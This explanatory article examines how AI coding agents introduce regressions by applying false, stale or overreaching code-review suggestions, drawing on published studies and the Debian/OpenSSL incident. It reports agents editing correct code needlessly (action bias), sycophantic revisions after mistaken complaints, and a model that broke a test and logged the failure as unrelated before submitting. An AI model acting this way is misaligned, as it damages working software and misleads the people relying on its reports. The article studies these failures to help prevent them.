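# Regressions introduced when coding agents apply incorrect review suggestions

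## How a review comment can break working code

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change goes into use. Michael Fagan turned this into a formal procedure in 1976, with assigned roles and face-to-face meetings. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from those meetings, through patches sent to mailing lists, to the web-based reviews that GitHub popularized after its launch in 2008.

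For most of the history of code review, people wrote and reviewed the code. In many software pipelines, AI agents (language models that can open files, run commands and edit code) now write the code, review it and make the edits that the review asks for. If a review comment is wrong, or the agent changes more than the comment asked for, a step meant to catch mistakes can break working code.

### The loop

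An author saves a code change as a commit, a snapshot in the project's history, and proposes one or more commits to the project as a pull request. There, others can read the diff (a list of the lines removed and added), comment on it and see the results of automatic tests. Reviewers often attach a comment to a hunk, which is one block of changed lines. A comment in which a reviewer points out a problem or suggests a change is called a finding.

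The author agent writes the code, and the reviewer agent comments on the change without editing it. Then either the author agent or a fixer, a separate session whose only job is to address the review, acts on the findings. One cycle of review followed by revision is called a round.

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a simple version of the loop in which one agent writes a bug fix, another comments on it, and a fixer addresses the comments. Each works in its own sandbox and can't see the others' conversations, so the fixer gets the code and the comments but not the first agent's reasons for writing the code that way.

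*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a more elaborate pipeline, in which three reviewers work without seeing one another's output and a further agent weighs their evidence and accepts or rejects the change. If that agent rejects the change, the author agent applies the suggestions. If it accepts the change, the author agent still rereads its diff and may fix any subtle bug it spots, so even a favourable review can lead to an edit. The procedure stops after two rounds.

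*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that writes mathematics in a form a computer can check. A repair agent works through a reviewer's comments until all are resolved or it reaches five iterations. The revised change does not trigger another review, because the cycle could then go on forever. This is a sensible engineering choice, but the loop can end with every comment resolved and the code still wrong.

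### A correct check, "corrected"

Suppose a Python program needs to know whether a list has an item at position `i`, counting from zero.

```python
def can_read(items, i):
    # True if items[i] exists, counting from 0
    if i < 0:
        return False
    return i < len(items)
```

The function is correct. A list of three items has positions 0, 1 and 2, so `can_read` should return true for 2 and false for 3, and it does. Now a reviewer agent comments that the last line has an off-by-one error and excludes the final item. The comment is a false alarm, a finding that reports a defect the code does not have. The fixer obliges anyway:

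```diff
-    return i < len(items)
+    return i <= len(items)
```

With three items, the function now accepts position 3, and the program crashes when it tries to read that position. This is a regression, meaning that behaviour that was correct before an edit is wrong after it. If a reviewer notices the error in a second round and the fixer changes the line back, two edits have left the code as it was. Programmers call this churn, meaning that lines are changed, and often changed back, whether or not behaviour improves. Churn can happen without a regression, for instance when a fixer adds a check the program doesn't need.

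Whether anyone notices the regression depends on the tests. If the original task was to add the two lines that reject negative positions, a test that `can_read(items, -1)` returns false would fail before that work and pass after it, so it is a fail-to-pass test. A test that position 3 is out of range would pass before the work and should keep passing after it, so it is a pass-to-pass test. The bad edit breaks the pass-to-pass test but not the fail-to-pass test. If the existing tests tried only positions 0, 1 and 7, they would all still pass and the bug would go undetected.

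A bug in Django, a web framework, shows why a project needs both tests aimed at the bug and regression tests. A file-processing routine crashed if its maximum number of passes was zero. *FC-SWE* (2026) compares patches for this bug by two differently trained models. Both patches passed the one test aimed at the bug, but one caused 30 failures among the regression tests and the other caused none.

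### Three routes to damage

The boundary check went wrong because the finding was false. False findings are common enough to matter. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews it studied from CodeRabbit, an AI review tool. Invalid suggestions were among the main reasons. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 discussions under AI comments that developers had left unresolved, and found that the most frequent explanations were incorrect suggestions and intentional design decisions.

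Agents can make unnecessary edits even without a specific false comment. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents asked to review and fix pull requests that were already correct made unnecessary code edits in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. This tendency is called action bias.

Repeated review sometimes catches errors that an earlier review introduced. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a reviewer agent suggested a correction that introduced a new error, and the next iteration caught it. The error was caught because the program failed when it ran, and each failed run sent the code back to the reviewer. An off-by-one error in a function that nobody calls with the boundary value would not trigger another review, because the program would still run without failing.

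A reasonable finding can also lead to damage if the fixer overreaches, meaning that it edits more than the finding asked for. Imbue gives an example from qutebrowser, a web browser. A strong model, Claude Opus, had correctly fixed how the program scaled percentages in colour values, and all tests passed. The reviewer agent correctly pointed out that the patch came with no new tests. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic. One existing test then failed, and Sonnet logged the failure as unrelated to its changes and submitted the code. Checking whether the finding was true would not have prevented this.

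The remaining route is stale evidence, a finding that was right about an earlier version of the code but is wrong about the current one. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a small case. A function shifted by 12 instead of 4, and a revision fixed it. The old failure report, accurate when the tests produced it, was then given for the next revision as if it described the repaired code, and that revision changed the shift back to 12.

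### Counting the expected damage

These routes fit into one piece of arithmetic. Take a number of findings, *N*. A share *w* of them are wrong about the code as it stands, which covers both false alarms and stale findings. The author agent or fixer applies a share *a* of the wrong ones, and a share *b* of those applied edits break something that worked. Right findings go through the same steps with shares of their own, *a′* and *b′*. Then:

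expected regressions = *N* × *w* × *a* × *b* + *N* × (1 − *w*) × *a′* × *b′*

This counts edits that break something, and two of them might break the same behaviour. The following table uses invented figures to show how the sum works.

| Invented figures | Wrong findings | Right findings |
|---|---|---|
| Out of 1,000 findings | 250 | 750 |
| Applied | 60%, or 150 | 90%, or 675 |
| Break working code | 10%, or 15 | 1%, or about 7 |

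Wrong findings cause roughly two thirds of the total of about 22 regressions. But right findings are so much more numerous that if 3% of their edits broke something instead of 1%, they would cause about 20 regressions, more than the wrong findings do. The two would cause equal numbers at a rate a little over 2%. So a team that worked only on making its reviewer agent more accurate could miss a large part of the damage, since overreach mostly happens when the coding agent applies right findings.

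People and agents may differ most in the share applied. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 GitHub projects and found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions AI agents made, against 56.5% of those from human reviewers. With 16.6% in both columns of the invented example, the expected regressions fall from 22 to about 5, but the number of right findings applied also falls, from 675 to about 125. Ignoring most comments is an easy way to avoid harm, and it gives up most of the benefit of review. The goal is a low *a* and a high *a′*, and a single adoption rate cannot show whether a pipeline has both.

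Their data also show that the public record contains few examples of agents reviewing agents' code. AI agents opened 155,397 of the conversations, but only 928 of those concerned code that an agent had written, and in 872 of the 928 the agent was reviewing its own work. Most of what is known about how AI comments fare in the field therefore comes from reviews of code that people wrote.

Multiplying shares from different studies is exact only if each share was measured on the findings that survived the previous step. If plausible mistakes are more likely both to get past the fixer and to break something, a breakage rate measured on a random set of wrong comments will be too low. The formula also leaves out the benefit of correct findings, so it can be used to compare two ways of running a review but not to decide whether the review is worth running.

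### A human precedent: Debian and OpenSSL

People have also made this kind of mistake without AI. The best-known case involves OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many programs, and Debian, a Linux distribution that packages its own copy. The comment came from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. It warned that OpenSSL's random number generator was reading memory that nothing had written to yet. Debian's *Bug#363516*, filed on 19 April 2006, asked for a generator that would run without such warnings.

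The warnings led to two lines in one file. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) shows that both lines are `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, apart from a compiler directive around one of them. One was in the function that returns random bytes, where it mixed in whatever the caller's buffer already held, and removing it would have done almost no harm. The other was in the function that feeds unpredictable data, or entropy, into the generator. With that line removed, the entropy a program supplied never reached the generator.

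The maintainer took care to ask before removing the lines. According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), he wrote to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list on 1 May 2006, pointed to both lines, and said he did not know how removing them would affect the generator. Someone with an openssl.org address answered: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." A second reply was also encouraging. Cox reads the exchange as a go-ahead, though when a commenter objected he conceded that it could be about temporary changes for debugging. He thinks the developers probably never looked at the code. One of the original bug reports had contained a correct fix, but the maintainer set it aside because other parts of the program triggered the same warning.

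After the change, the only input to the generator that varied much was the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program. Affected machines could produce only 32,767 different SSH keys of a given type and size, few enough for an attacker to generate them all in advance. Debian had closed the bug report on 14 May 2006. According to the security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), the flaw was caused by "an incorrect Debian-specific change" and the first vulnerable package dates from 17 September 2006. The advisory was published about twenty months later, on 13 May 2008.

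Tests would probably not have found the fault sooner. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught it, because the output of any single process still looked random and the fault showed only when two processes produced the same numbers. Correcting the package did not replace the weak keys already in use. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily after the disclosure and found 751 with vulnerable certificates. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that had been vulnerable at the start of the survey still were.

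The OpenSSL regression was a case of overreach. Valgrind's warning that the program read uninitialized memory was accurate, though one could call it a false alarm because the OpenSSL developers had done that on purpose. The warning concerned only buffers that nobody had filled, but the reviewers approved a change that discarded the contents of every buffer, including the ones full of good random data.

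### How often ordinary fixes break things

Debian's case is famous because it was so bad, and it doesn't show how often fixes go wrong. Researchers have measured this in ordinary software and got quite different results depending on what they counted.

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. They judged at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes to be incorrect, with effects that reached users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks running at once, the figure was 39%. An incorrect fix may not have broken anything new, so these figures are upper bounds on regressions more than estimates. Developers who had never touched the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes. Without their share of the correct fixes, this doesn't show that newcomers do worse,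 so it is weak evidence about agents that start each session without knowing the code.

*RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) reports that 11,910 of the 97,347 pull requests merged into Firefox between May 2019 and January 2025 (12.2%) introduced at least one bug, although they had been through testing and code review. In one, a developer's fix for a missing scrollbar on the settings page made the search box jump whenever a search found nothing. The count covers new features as well as fixes, and the researchers consider it conservative because some bugs are never found or never traced to their cause.

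Small edits look safer, since Purushothaman and Perry put the chance that a one-line change introduces an error at under 4%. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects. That figure is a share of bugs, not of fixes, and it includes fixes that failed without breaking anything else.

The 1% in the invented example looks low compared with these numbers. At 4%, the 675 correct findings that the fixer applied would break code 27 times, and at Firefox's 12.2%, about 82 times. The Firefox rate is probably too high here, because a pull request is usually a bigger edit than the response to one comment. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents worked through chains of requests on the same code, and regressions were the most common kind of first failure for every model, at 37% to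 55%. The tests that broke mostly covered behaviour that the agent had added for an earlier request, in a conversation it could no longer access. However, those percentages are shares of failures, so they can't be used as values for *b* or *b′*, which are the shares of applied edits that break something.

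## Checking a review comment before acting on it

The calculation of expected regressions starts from *w*, the share of findings that are wrong about the current code. This share varies between projects because it depends on the reviewer and on how much of the code was buggy to begin with. Researchers have measured a similar rate, how often an AI reviewer rejects correct code, and found values from about 6% to over 90%.

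### Correct programs that reviewers reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired the correct solution to each with a buggy version of the same function. Five models read the task description and one of the two versions, then judged whether the code met the description without being able to run it. The correct versions are needed to detect a model that rejects everything, since such a model would catch every bug.

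Each model was tested with three prompts. One required only a yes or no, another also required a short explanation, and the longest required a verdict, an explanation of any "no" and a corrected program. The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs from MBPP, a collection of basic programming problems.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
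| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o changed the most. It rejected 184 correct programs when asked for a yes or a no, and 451 with the longest prompt, which asked for an explanation and a fix. The longest prompt could catch at most 19 more buggy programs, because the yes-or-no prompt had missed only 19. Asking for only an explanation had mixed effects, and slightly helped Claude and Mistral on MBPP. But asking for an explanation and a fix produced more false rejections than asking for a yes or a no in all fifteen combinations of model and collection.

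This is a problem for a review loop because a fixer needs comments that explain what is wrong and preferably propose a repair. Jin and Chen suggest that longer prompts may imply a stricter standard. Their prompts also asked for the verdict first, so each model was explaining a decision it had already made. The results therefore don't show that reasoning before the verdict is harmful.

The functions were short, and a few of the rejections may be defensible because some descriptions are ambiguous. All five models are now old, but the kinds of mistake they made are still a useful guide to what a false comment looks like.

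### Four common false reasons

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by the main reason given. Four reasons accounted for 87.2% of them, and complaints about style or speed were rare. Here are four correct functions, invented for illustration, each with its requirement as a comment.

```python
# Return the largest number in a non-empty list.
def largest(nums):
    best = nums[0]
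    for n in nums[1:]:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best

# Return the average of a non-empty list of numbers.
def mean(nums):
    return sum(nums) / len(nums)

# Return the whole numbers from 1 up to and including n.
def count_to(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))

# Remove the first occurrence of ch from text.
def remove_first(text, ch):
    return text.replace(ch, "", 1)
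```

A reviewer agent could make one false comment of each class about them:

| Class | Share | False comment | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | `largest` skips the first number and can miss the maximum. | `best` starts as the first number, so `largest([5, 2, 3])` returns 5. |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | `mean` must round to two decimal places. | The requirement does not mention rounding. |
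| Boundary error | 13.2% | `count_to` goes one too far and should use `range(1, n)`. | Python's `range` stops before its second number, so `count_to(3)` returns 1, 2, 3. |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | `remove_first` leaves later copies of the letter in place. | The requirement asks for the first copy only. |

All of these comments are plausible, since programmers do skip elements and miscount ranges. Jin and Chen suspect that the models treat the fact that a mistake is common as proof that the code contains it. The largest class of comments is also the vaguest, consisting of broad complaints that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example to check.

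Sometimes the explanation reveals the error. GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it rejected code that the explanation described as fine. But an explanation that matches the verdict is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the false rejections had one.

### What newer reviewers get wrong

Reviewers from late 2026 raise far fewer false alarms, at least when they can run the code. Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026). All 90 had passed the ordinary tests for their task, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the whole repository, run commands and write their own tests. They were told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters.

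Opus, the largest of the three models, rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches (6%) whether at low, medium or high effort. Sonnet rejected 2 or 3, and Haiku, the smallest, rejected between 2 and 7 (up to 20%). These rates are far below GPT-4o's 88%, but the models, tools and instructions all changed at once, so a team can't tell from this comparison which change to copy.

The 6% figure is also uncertain. With only 35 patches, 2 rejections are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The researchers also corrected 11 of their 90 labels after the reviews had run, and under the original labels Opus rejected 3 to 5 of 30 correct patches, or 10% to 17%. These figures count only rejections of whole patches. A reviewer can accept a patch and still attach remarks to it, which a fixer that acts on every remark would follow. The study does not give a false-alarm rate per comment, which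 is the most important figure for a review loop.

The reviewers raised few false alarms, but they also accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and effort.

Across all the settings, reviewers rejected 27 correct patches, and Shen and colleagues had AI coders classify the reason for each rejection. Eighteen rejections cited a real defect that Django's official fix shares, five cited a real defect outside the task, and one cited a real defect within it. Only one described a defect that does not occur, and the coders could not verify the other two. No person checked this coding. If it is correct, the typical mistake has changed since GPT-4o, and newer reviewers are mostly right about what the code does but wrong about whether the patch should change it. A fixer that changed those eighteen patches to satisfy the reviewer would make Django depart from the behavior its maintainers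 chose, which other code may depend on.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) found the same gap on a larger scale. Ten models searched 20 whole repositories for bugs, and a panel of AI judges checked a sample of the findings. The judges had to demonstrate each bug by running the code. They confirmed about 85% of the sampled findings, with rates of 64% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, and 89% to 95% for the other models in the sample. But at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that the maintainers fixed in the following 18 months.

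Part of this is because maintainers keep fixing old bugs for years. Even allowing for that, Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs would still be there after a decade. The agents tended to find local faults. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of their findings, compared with 10% of the maintainers' fixes.

A reviewer can also get high usefulness ratings by making safe remarks. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) tested nine review systems on pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems found about a third. Usefulness is also hard to measure. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 means they always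 agreed.

### What developers do with the comments

Laboratory tests have known answers, but they leave out most of what a real project contains. Field studies cover real projects, but the only evidence of whether a review comment was correct is what developers said or did.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* used GPT-5.1 to sort developers' replies to 31,073 CodeRabbit comments, after checking its labels against human labels on a sample. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected the rest. Of the 17,500 rejected comments, 43.3% reported a problem that did not exist (7,570 comments, or 24% of all those that got a reply). Another 42.0% were technically valid, but the developer had chosen the simpler code on purpose or just preferred it. The others were outside the scope of the change (10.0%) or redundant (4.7%).

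CodeRabbit made 332,693 comments in these projects, and the study excluded the 91% that nobody answered. This could bias the result either way. Developers may fix a problem that a comment correctly points out without replying, which would make the answered comments look worse than the rest, or they may silently skip bad comments, which would make the answered ones look better. The known false alarms make up only 2% of all the comments, so the true share could be well below 24%, but the data don't rule out a higher one. CodeRabbit also improved over the two years to September 2025, with the share of comments that developers accepted growing by about half a percentage point a month.

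CodeRabbit misunderstood the code it was commenting on in 43.4% of its false alarms, and missed how the wider system was meant to work in 43.0%. One comment warned that a page-loading loop might never end, but the server decided when to stop. Another 10.3% came from not seeing code in other files, such as a validation function that already handled the case. Comments about what the code does were invalid more often than comments about how easy it is to maintain (35.1% against 25.1%). This raises the risk of regressions, because an edit meant to change behaviour is more likely to break it.

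Of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, 67 (14%) were about incorrect suggestions. In four of those, the agent had made something up, such as a warning that a change had deleted Java setup steps that never existed. In 112 discussions the developer defended a deliberate design decision, and in 12 the agent had missed a fix that was already there. In 114 the developer had accepted the comment but never closed the thread. The 14% is not an overall error rate, because the sample excludes threads marked as resolved, which made up 55% to 73% of comments depending on the tool.

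In the same study, developers acted on 75.5% of comments that came with a ready-made code change, against 64.6% of those without one. The comments with a code change may have been better, but a one-click patch is also easier to accept, and nobody in the study checked whether the accepted comments were correct.

Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24.0%, the developers fixed the problem differently, so the problem was probably real, but the developers did not want the proposed code.

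Adopted AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code to a file, compared with 0.09 for adopted human suggestions. AI suggestions also slightly raised cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, while human suggestions lowered it. These differences are tiny for a single edit, but they could add up if an agent acts on every comment.

In all three of these studies, a person decided whether to apply each comment. An author agent that applies every comment skips that check. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, AI agents made 88,011 code suggestions, and projects adopted only 16.6% of them. If the 28.7% holds for every suggestion that developers turned down, about 21,000 suggestions, or 24% of the total, were incorrect, and an agent that applies everything would have applied them all. The match with CodeRabbit's 24% is partly luck, because both figures are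 based on the minority of comments that someone answered.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can be wrong most of the times it flags a patch if most of the patches it reads are correct. Suppose an author agent produces 100 patches, 10 of them buggy, and the reviewer flags 80% of the buggy patches and 20% of the correct ones. It then flags 8 buggy patches and 18 correct ones, so only 31% of its flags are right. A fixer that acted on every flag would edit more than twice as many correct patches as buggy ones.

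In general, if a share *p* of patches is buggy, and the reviewer flags a share *t* of the buggy ones and a share *f* of the correct ones, then:

share of flags that are right = *p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The next table puts measured rates into the same 100 patches.

| Reviewer | Buggy patches flagged, of 10 | Correct patches flagged, of 90 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
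| The invented one | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| GPT-4o on MBPP, yes or no only | 9.6 | 32.3 | 23% |
| GPT-4o on MBPP, with explanation and fix | 10 | 79.1 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on Django, medium effort | 5.3 | 5.1 | 51% |

Opus finds about half as many of the bugs as GPT-4o, but its lower false-alarm rate still makes it a much safer source of edits. The rows aren't a fair comparison of the models, because the wrong Django patches had all passed their ordinary tests and were harder to catch.

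The share of buggy patches matters as much. Shen and colleagues report that stricter tests reject about 17% of the agent-written Django patches that pass ordinary tests. At that rate, 65% of Opus's flags would be right. If half the patches were buggy, about 90% of its flags would be right. So the same comment deserves more trust on a rough first draft than on code that has worked for years.

A reviewer can also be right to reject a patch but give the wrong reason. In 146 of the 205 cases where the Claude reviewers rejected a wrong patch, they named the defect that the strict tests had caught, and in another 23 they named part of it. In the other 36, they named something else. Some of those were real defects too, but a fixer that acts on the stated reason might leave the original bug in place and change working code.

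### A triage procedure

These errors suggest three checks for a finding before anyone edits the code. They go from cheapest to most expensive.

1. Check that the comment describes the current code. Find the lines it refers to in the latest version, and look at what surrounds them.
2. Name the requirement that the code violates. It can come from the task, the documentation or an existing test, but it has to be written down somewhere.
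3. Give an input that shows the failure, with the expected output and the actual one, and run it on the current version.

The first check, whether the comment matches the current code, can take seconds. One developer in the study by Cynthia and colleagues answered a warning about unsafe input with "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." CodeRabbit once warned that a helper function used two names the file no longer imported, but the developer had already removed the function. An automated pipeline can do part of this work by storing the commit each finding refers to and rechecking any finding whose lines have since changed.

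The second check targets added requirements and misread specifications, which together made up about a quarter of the false reasons that Jin and Chen collected. It helps to quote the specification's exact words. For example, putting "the first occurrence" next to the complaint about `remove_first` shows that the two don't match. This check also catches most of the errors newer reviewers make, which are reports of real defects outside the patch's scope. Those defects may well deserve their own issue, but they don't justify an edit to this change.

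Running code on a test input settles many disagreements that reading the code can't. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a hunt for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, some of them told to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist. They reported a padding oracle, a weakness that lets an attacker decode messages by watching how a program responds to malformed ones. A single test refuted it. Agents that share a misunderstanding will agree however many there are, so a second opinion is much weaker evidence than an input that makes the code fail.

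A failing input demonstrates a bug only if the code's behavior violates a requirement. The Claude reviewers supported 216 of their 232 rejections with a concrete input or a command they had run. The other 16 had neither, so at least 11 of the 27 false alarms included such evidence. In those cases, the reviewers showed what the code did but were wrong to think it should do something else.

Checking the comment on the earlier `can_read` function takes a minute. The reviewer agent claimed that the last line excluded the final item. That line is still there, so the comment isn't stale. The function should return true if `items[i]` exists. In a list of three items, the final position is 2, and `can_read(items, 2)` returns true, so the reviewer agent was wrong and the code should stay as it is.

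Jin and Chen recommend asking reviewers for the violated clause and a counterexample, though they did not test that advice by itself. They did test a filter that runs the original code and the proposed fix through the same tests, and it reduced false rejections for all five models.

A finding that passes all three checks can still come with a bad fix. When the five models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations described the symptom correctly at least 91% of the time but identified the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and collection. The failing input is worth keeping, but the reviewer's diagnosis and suggested patch are only guesses at the cause.

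Some real defects will fail the third check. Bugs that depend on timing may not appear on demand, and no single run of the broken Debian package would have looked wrong. A missing input therefore means that nobody has yet shown the code to be broken, not that the finding is false. When the comment concerns security or concurrency, a person who knows the system should look at it before an agent edits anything.

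## Deciding whether to edit, and how much

When the author agent or the fixer receives a finding, it decides whether to change the code and, if so, whether to do exactly what the finding asked or go further. In the formula for expected regressions, the first decision sets *a*, the share of wrong findings the agent applies, and the second affects *b* and *b′*, the shares of applied edits that break something. Researchers have tested the first decision by giving agents reports of bugs that no longer exist. The best evidence on the second comes from agents responding to correct review comments.

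### Reports of bugs that no longer exist

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built the FixedBench test from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That dataset collects real GitHub issues from Python projects, each with the developers' own fix and tests. They applied the developers' fix before giving the agent the original bug report, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty, but any other changed line counted as a failure.

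The five models made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the project was installed and ready to run and the latest commit in its history was the fix. The three best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex, left the code alone at most 67% of the time.

Better evidence helped a little. When the researchers added a passing test for the fixed bug, the share of cases in which Sonnet left the code alone rose from 65.0% to 72.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini's share rose from 60.5% to 70.0%. When they removed the project history and the working installation, the rates fell to 50.0% and 52.5%. Extra reasoning made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort and 65.8% at the highest, but in only 60.5% in the main experiment, which also used the highest effort. The 4.3-point gain from extra effort is therefore smaller than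 the 5.3-point difference between two runs at the same setting.

Gloaguen and colleagues think training causes this action bias, because the coding tasks models are trained on nearly always need a change. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

In an earlier published run with more models and 235 tasks, the same group, the ETH SRI Lab, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 left the code alone about half the time, and most other models did so less than 30% of the time. On one task, GPT-5.4 mini edited Django's PostgreSQL client before running a test or looking at the history. On another, GLM-5 discovered that an earlier commit had already fixed the reported bug, then edited unrelated code to fix a bug that didn't exist.

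### Four prompts

Gloaguen and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on two of the models. The percentages below are the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Instructions added to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | Edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
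| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The second row should worry anyone who runs a review loop, because fixer prompts tend to resemble it. Imbue's original prompt, for example, told the fixer to "Fix the issues identified in the review comments."

The third row, where the agent was asked to reproduce the bug, is more surprising. An agent that tries to trigger a bug in code that is already fixed should find that nothing goes wrong. But the request made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. In the ETH SRI Lab's earlier run, GPT-5.4 mini improved slightly with the same request, from 24% to 30%, and reached 77% with explicit permission to abstain. Asking for reproduction therefore has a small or unreliable effect, while permission to abstain has a large effect in both runs.

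To find out why, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify what Sonnet did in each run. With the prompt, Sonnet reproduced the bug before editing in 70.0% of runs, up from 42.5% with the bare bug report, and acknowledged that the bug was already fixed in 79.5%, up from 68.0%. It acknowledged this about as often with the abstain-or-fix prompt (81.0%), but left the code alone in 80.5% of runs with that prompt and only 65.5% with the other. GPT-5.4's labels were imperfect (it found three quarters of the behaviours that people had marked in a sample), but that can't explain a 15-point gap.

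So Sonnet usually recognized that the bug was gone and edited anyway. The wording of the reproduce prompt helps explain this. After the reproduction step, it continues: "Then fix the issue and verify the reproduction now fails." This instruction applies even if the agent finds no issue. The abstain-or-fix prompt also lets the agent finish without editing.

The needless edits fit this explanation. When Sonnet changed code under the default prompt, 87.1% of runs included a fix for something other than the reported bug, and 47.1% included an edit that did not affect the program's behavior. Runs in which it left the code alone were more likely to include a new test (69.2% against 41.4%). Adding a test also produces a visible result, and is much safer than changing code unnecessarily.

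In a review loop, checking findings can prevent needless edits only if the fixer is allowed to close a finding without making an edit. A pipeline that runs until every comment is resolved should count "could not reproduce, no change made" as a resolution.

### What permission to abstain costs

An agent that is allowed to leave code unchanged will sometimes do so even when the code is broken. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks to which they had applied a failed patch from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano. The bug was still there, so the agent should have edited the code.

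| | Sonnet 4.6, bare report | Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | GPT-5.4 mini, bare report | GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly left the code alone | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Fixed the bug | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

The drop in fixes is small and within the margin of error, but only because the agents fixed so few of these bugs to begin with. On the same tasks without the failed patch, they fixed 27.3% and 24.4%. Permission to abstain did no measurable harm on ordinary bugs that nobody had touched.

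The default behaviour looks even worse compared with the main experiment. Given only the bug report, Sonnet edited 35.0% of the correct programs but only 29.3% of the broken ones, and GPT-5.4 mini edited 39.5% and 22.7%, respectively. The two sets of tasks differ, since the broken programs contain only bugs that GPT-5 nano had failed to fix. Still, this is what one would expect from agents that look for signs of a fix without checking whether it works. A fixer in a second round is in a similar position, because the code contains its own first attempt.

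### From needless edits to broken code

FixedBench counts needless edits, not regressions, so it is evidence about *a* but not *b*. Nearly half of Sonnet's editing runs included an edit that did nothing, and the study does not report how often the other editing runs broke something.

A stale bug report is also an imperfect stand-in for a false finding. The report describes a bug that once existed, often with steps to trigger it, and the project's history contains the fix. A false finding has no fix commit for the agent to discover, so the runs without history may be the closer match. A false finding may also point to a specific line and include a suggested patch, which makes it easier to act on. I suspect false findings lead to needless edits more often, but FixedBench doesn't show whether they do.

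In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) studied a situation closer to a false review finding and used newer models. Five Gemini models worked on coding tasks while a simulated user made mistaken complaints that named no failing case. Bui counted needless edits and broken requirements separately.

| Model | Edited the code after a mistaken complaint | Broke a requirement that had been met |
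|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 57.9% | 7.9% |

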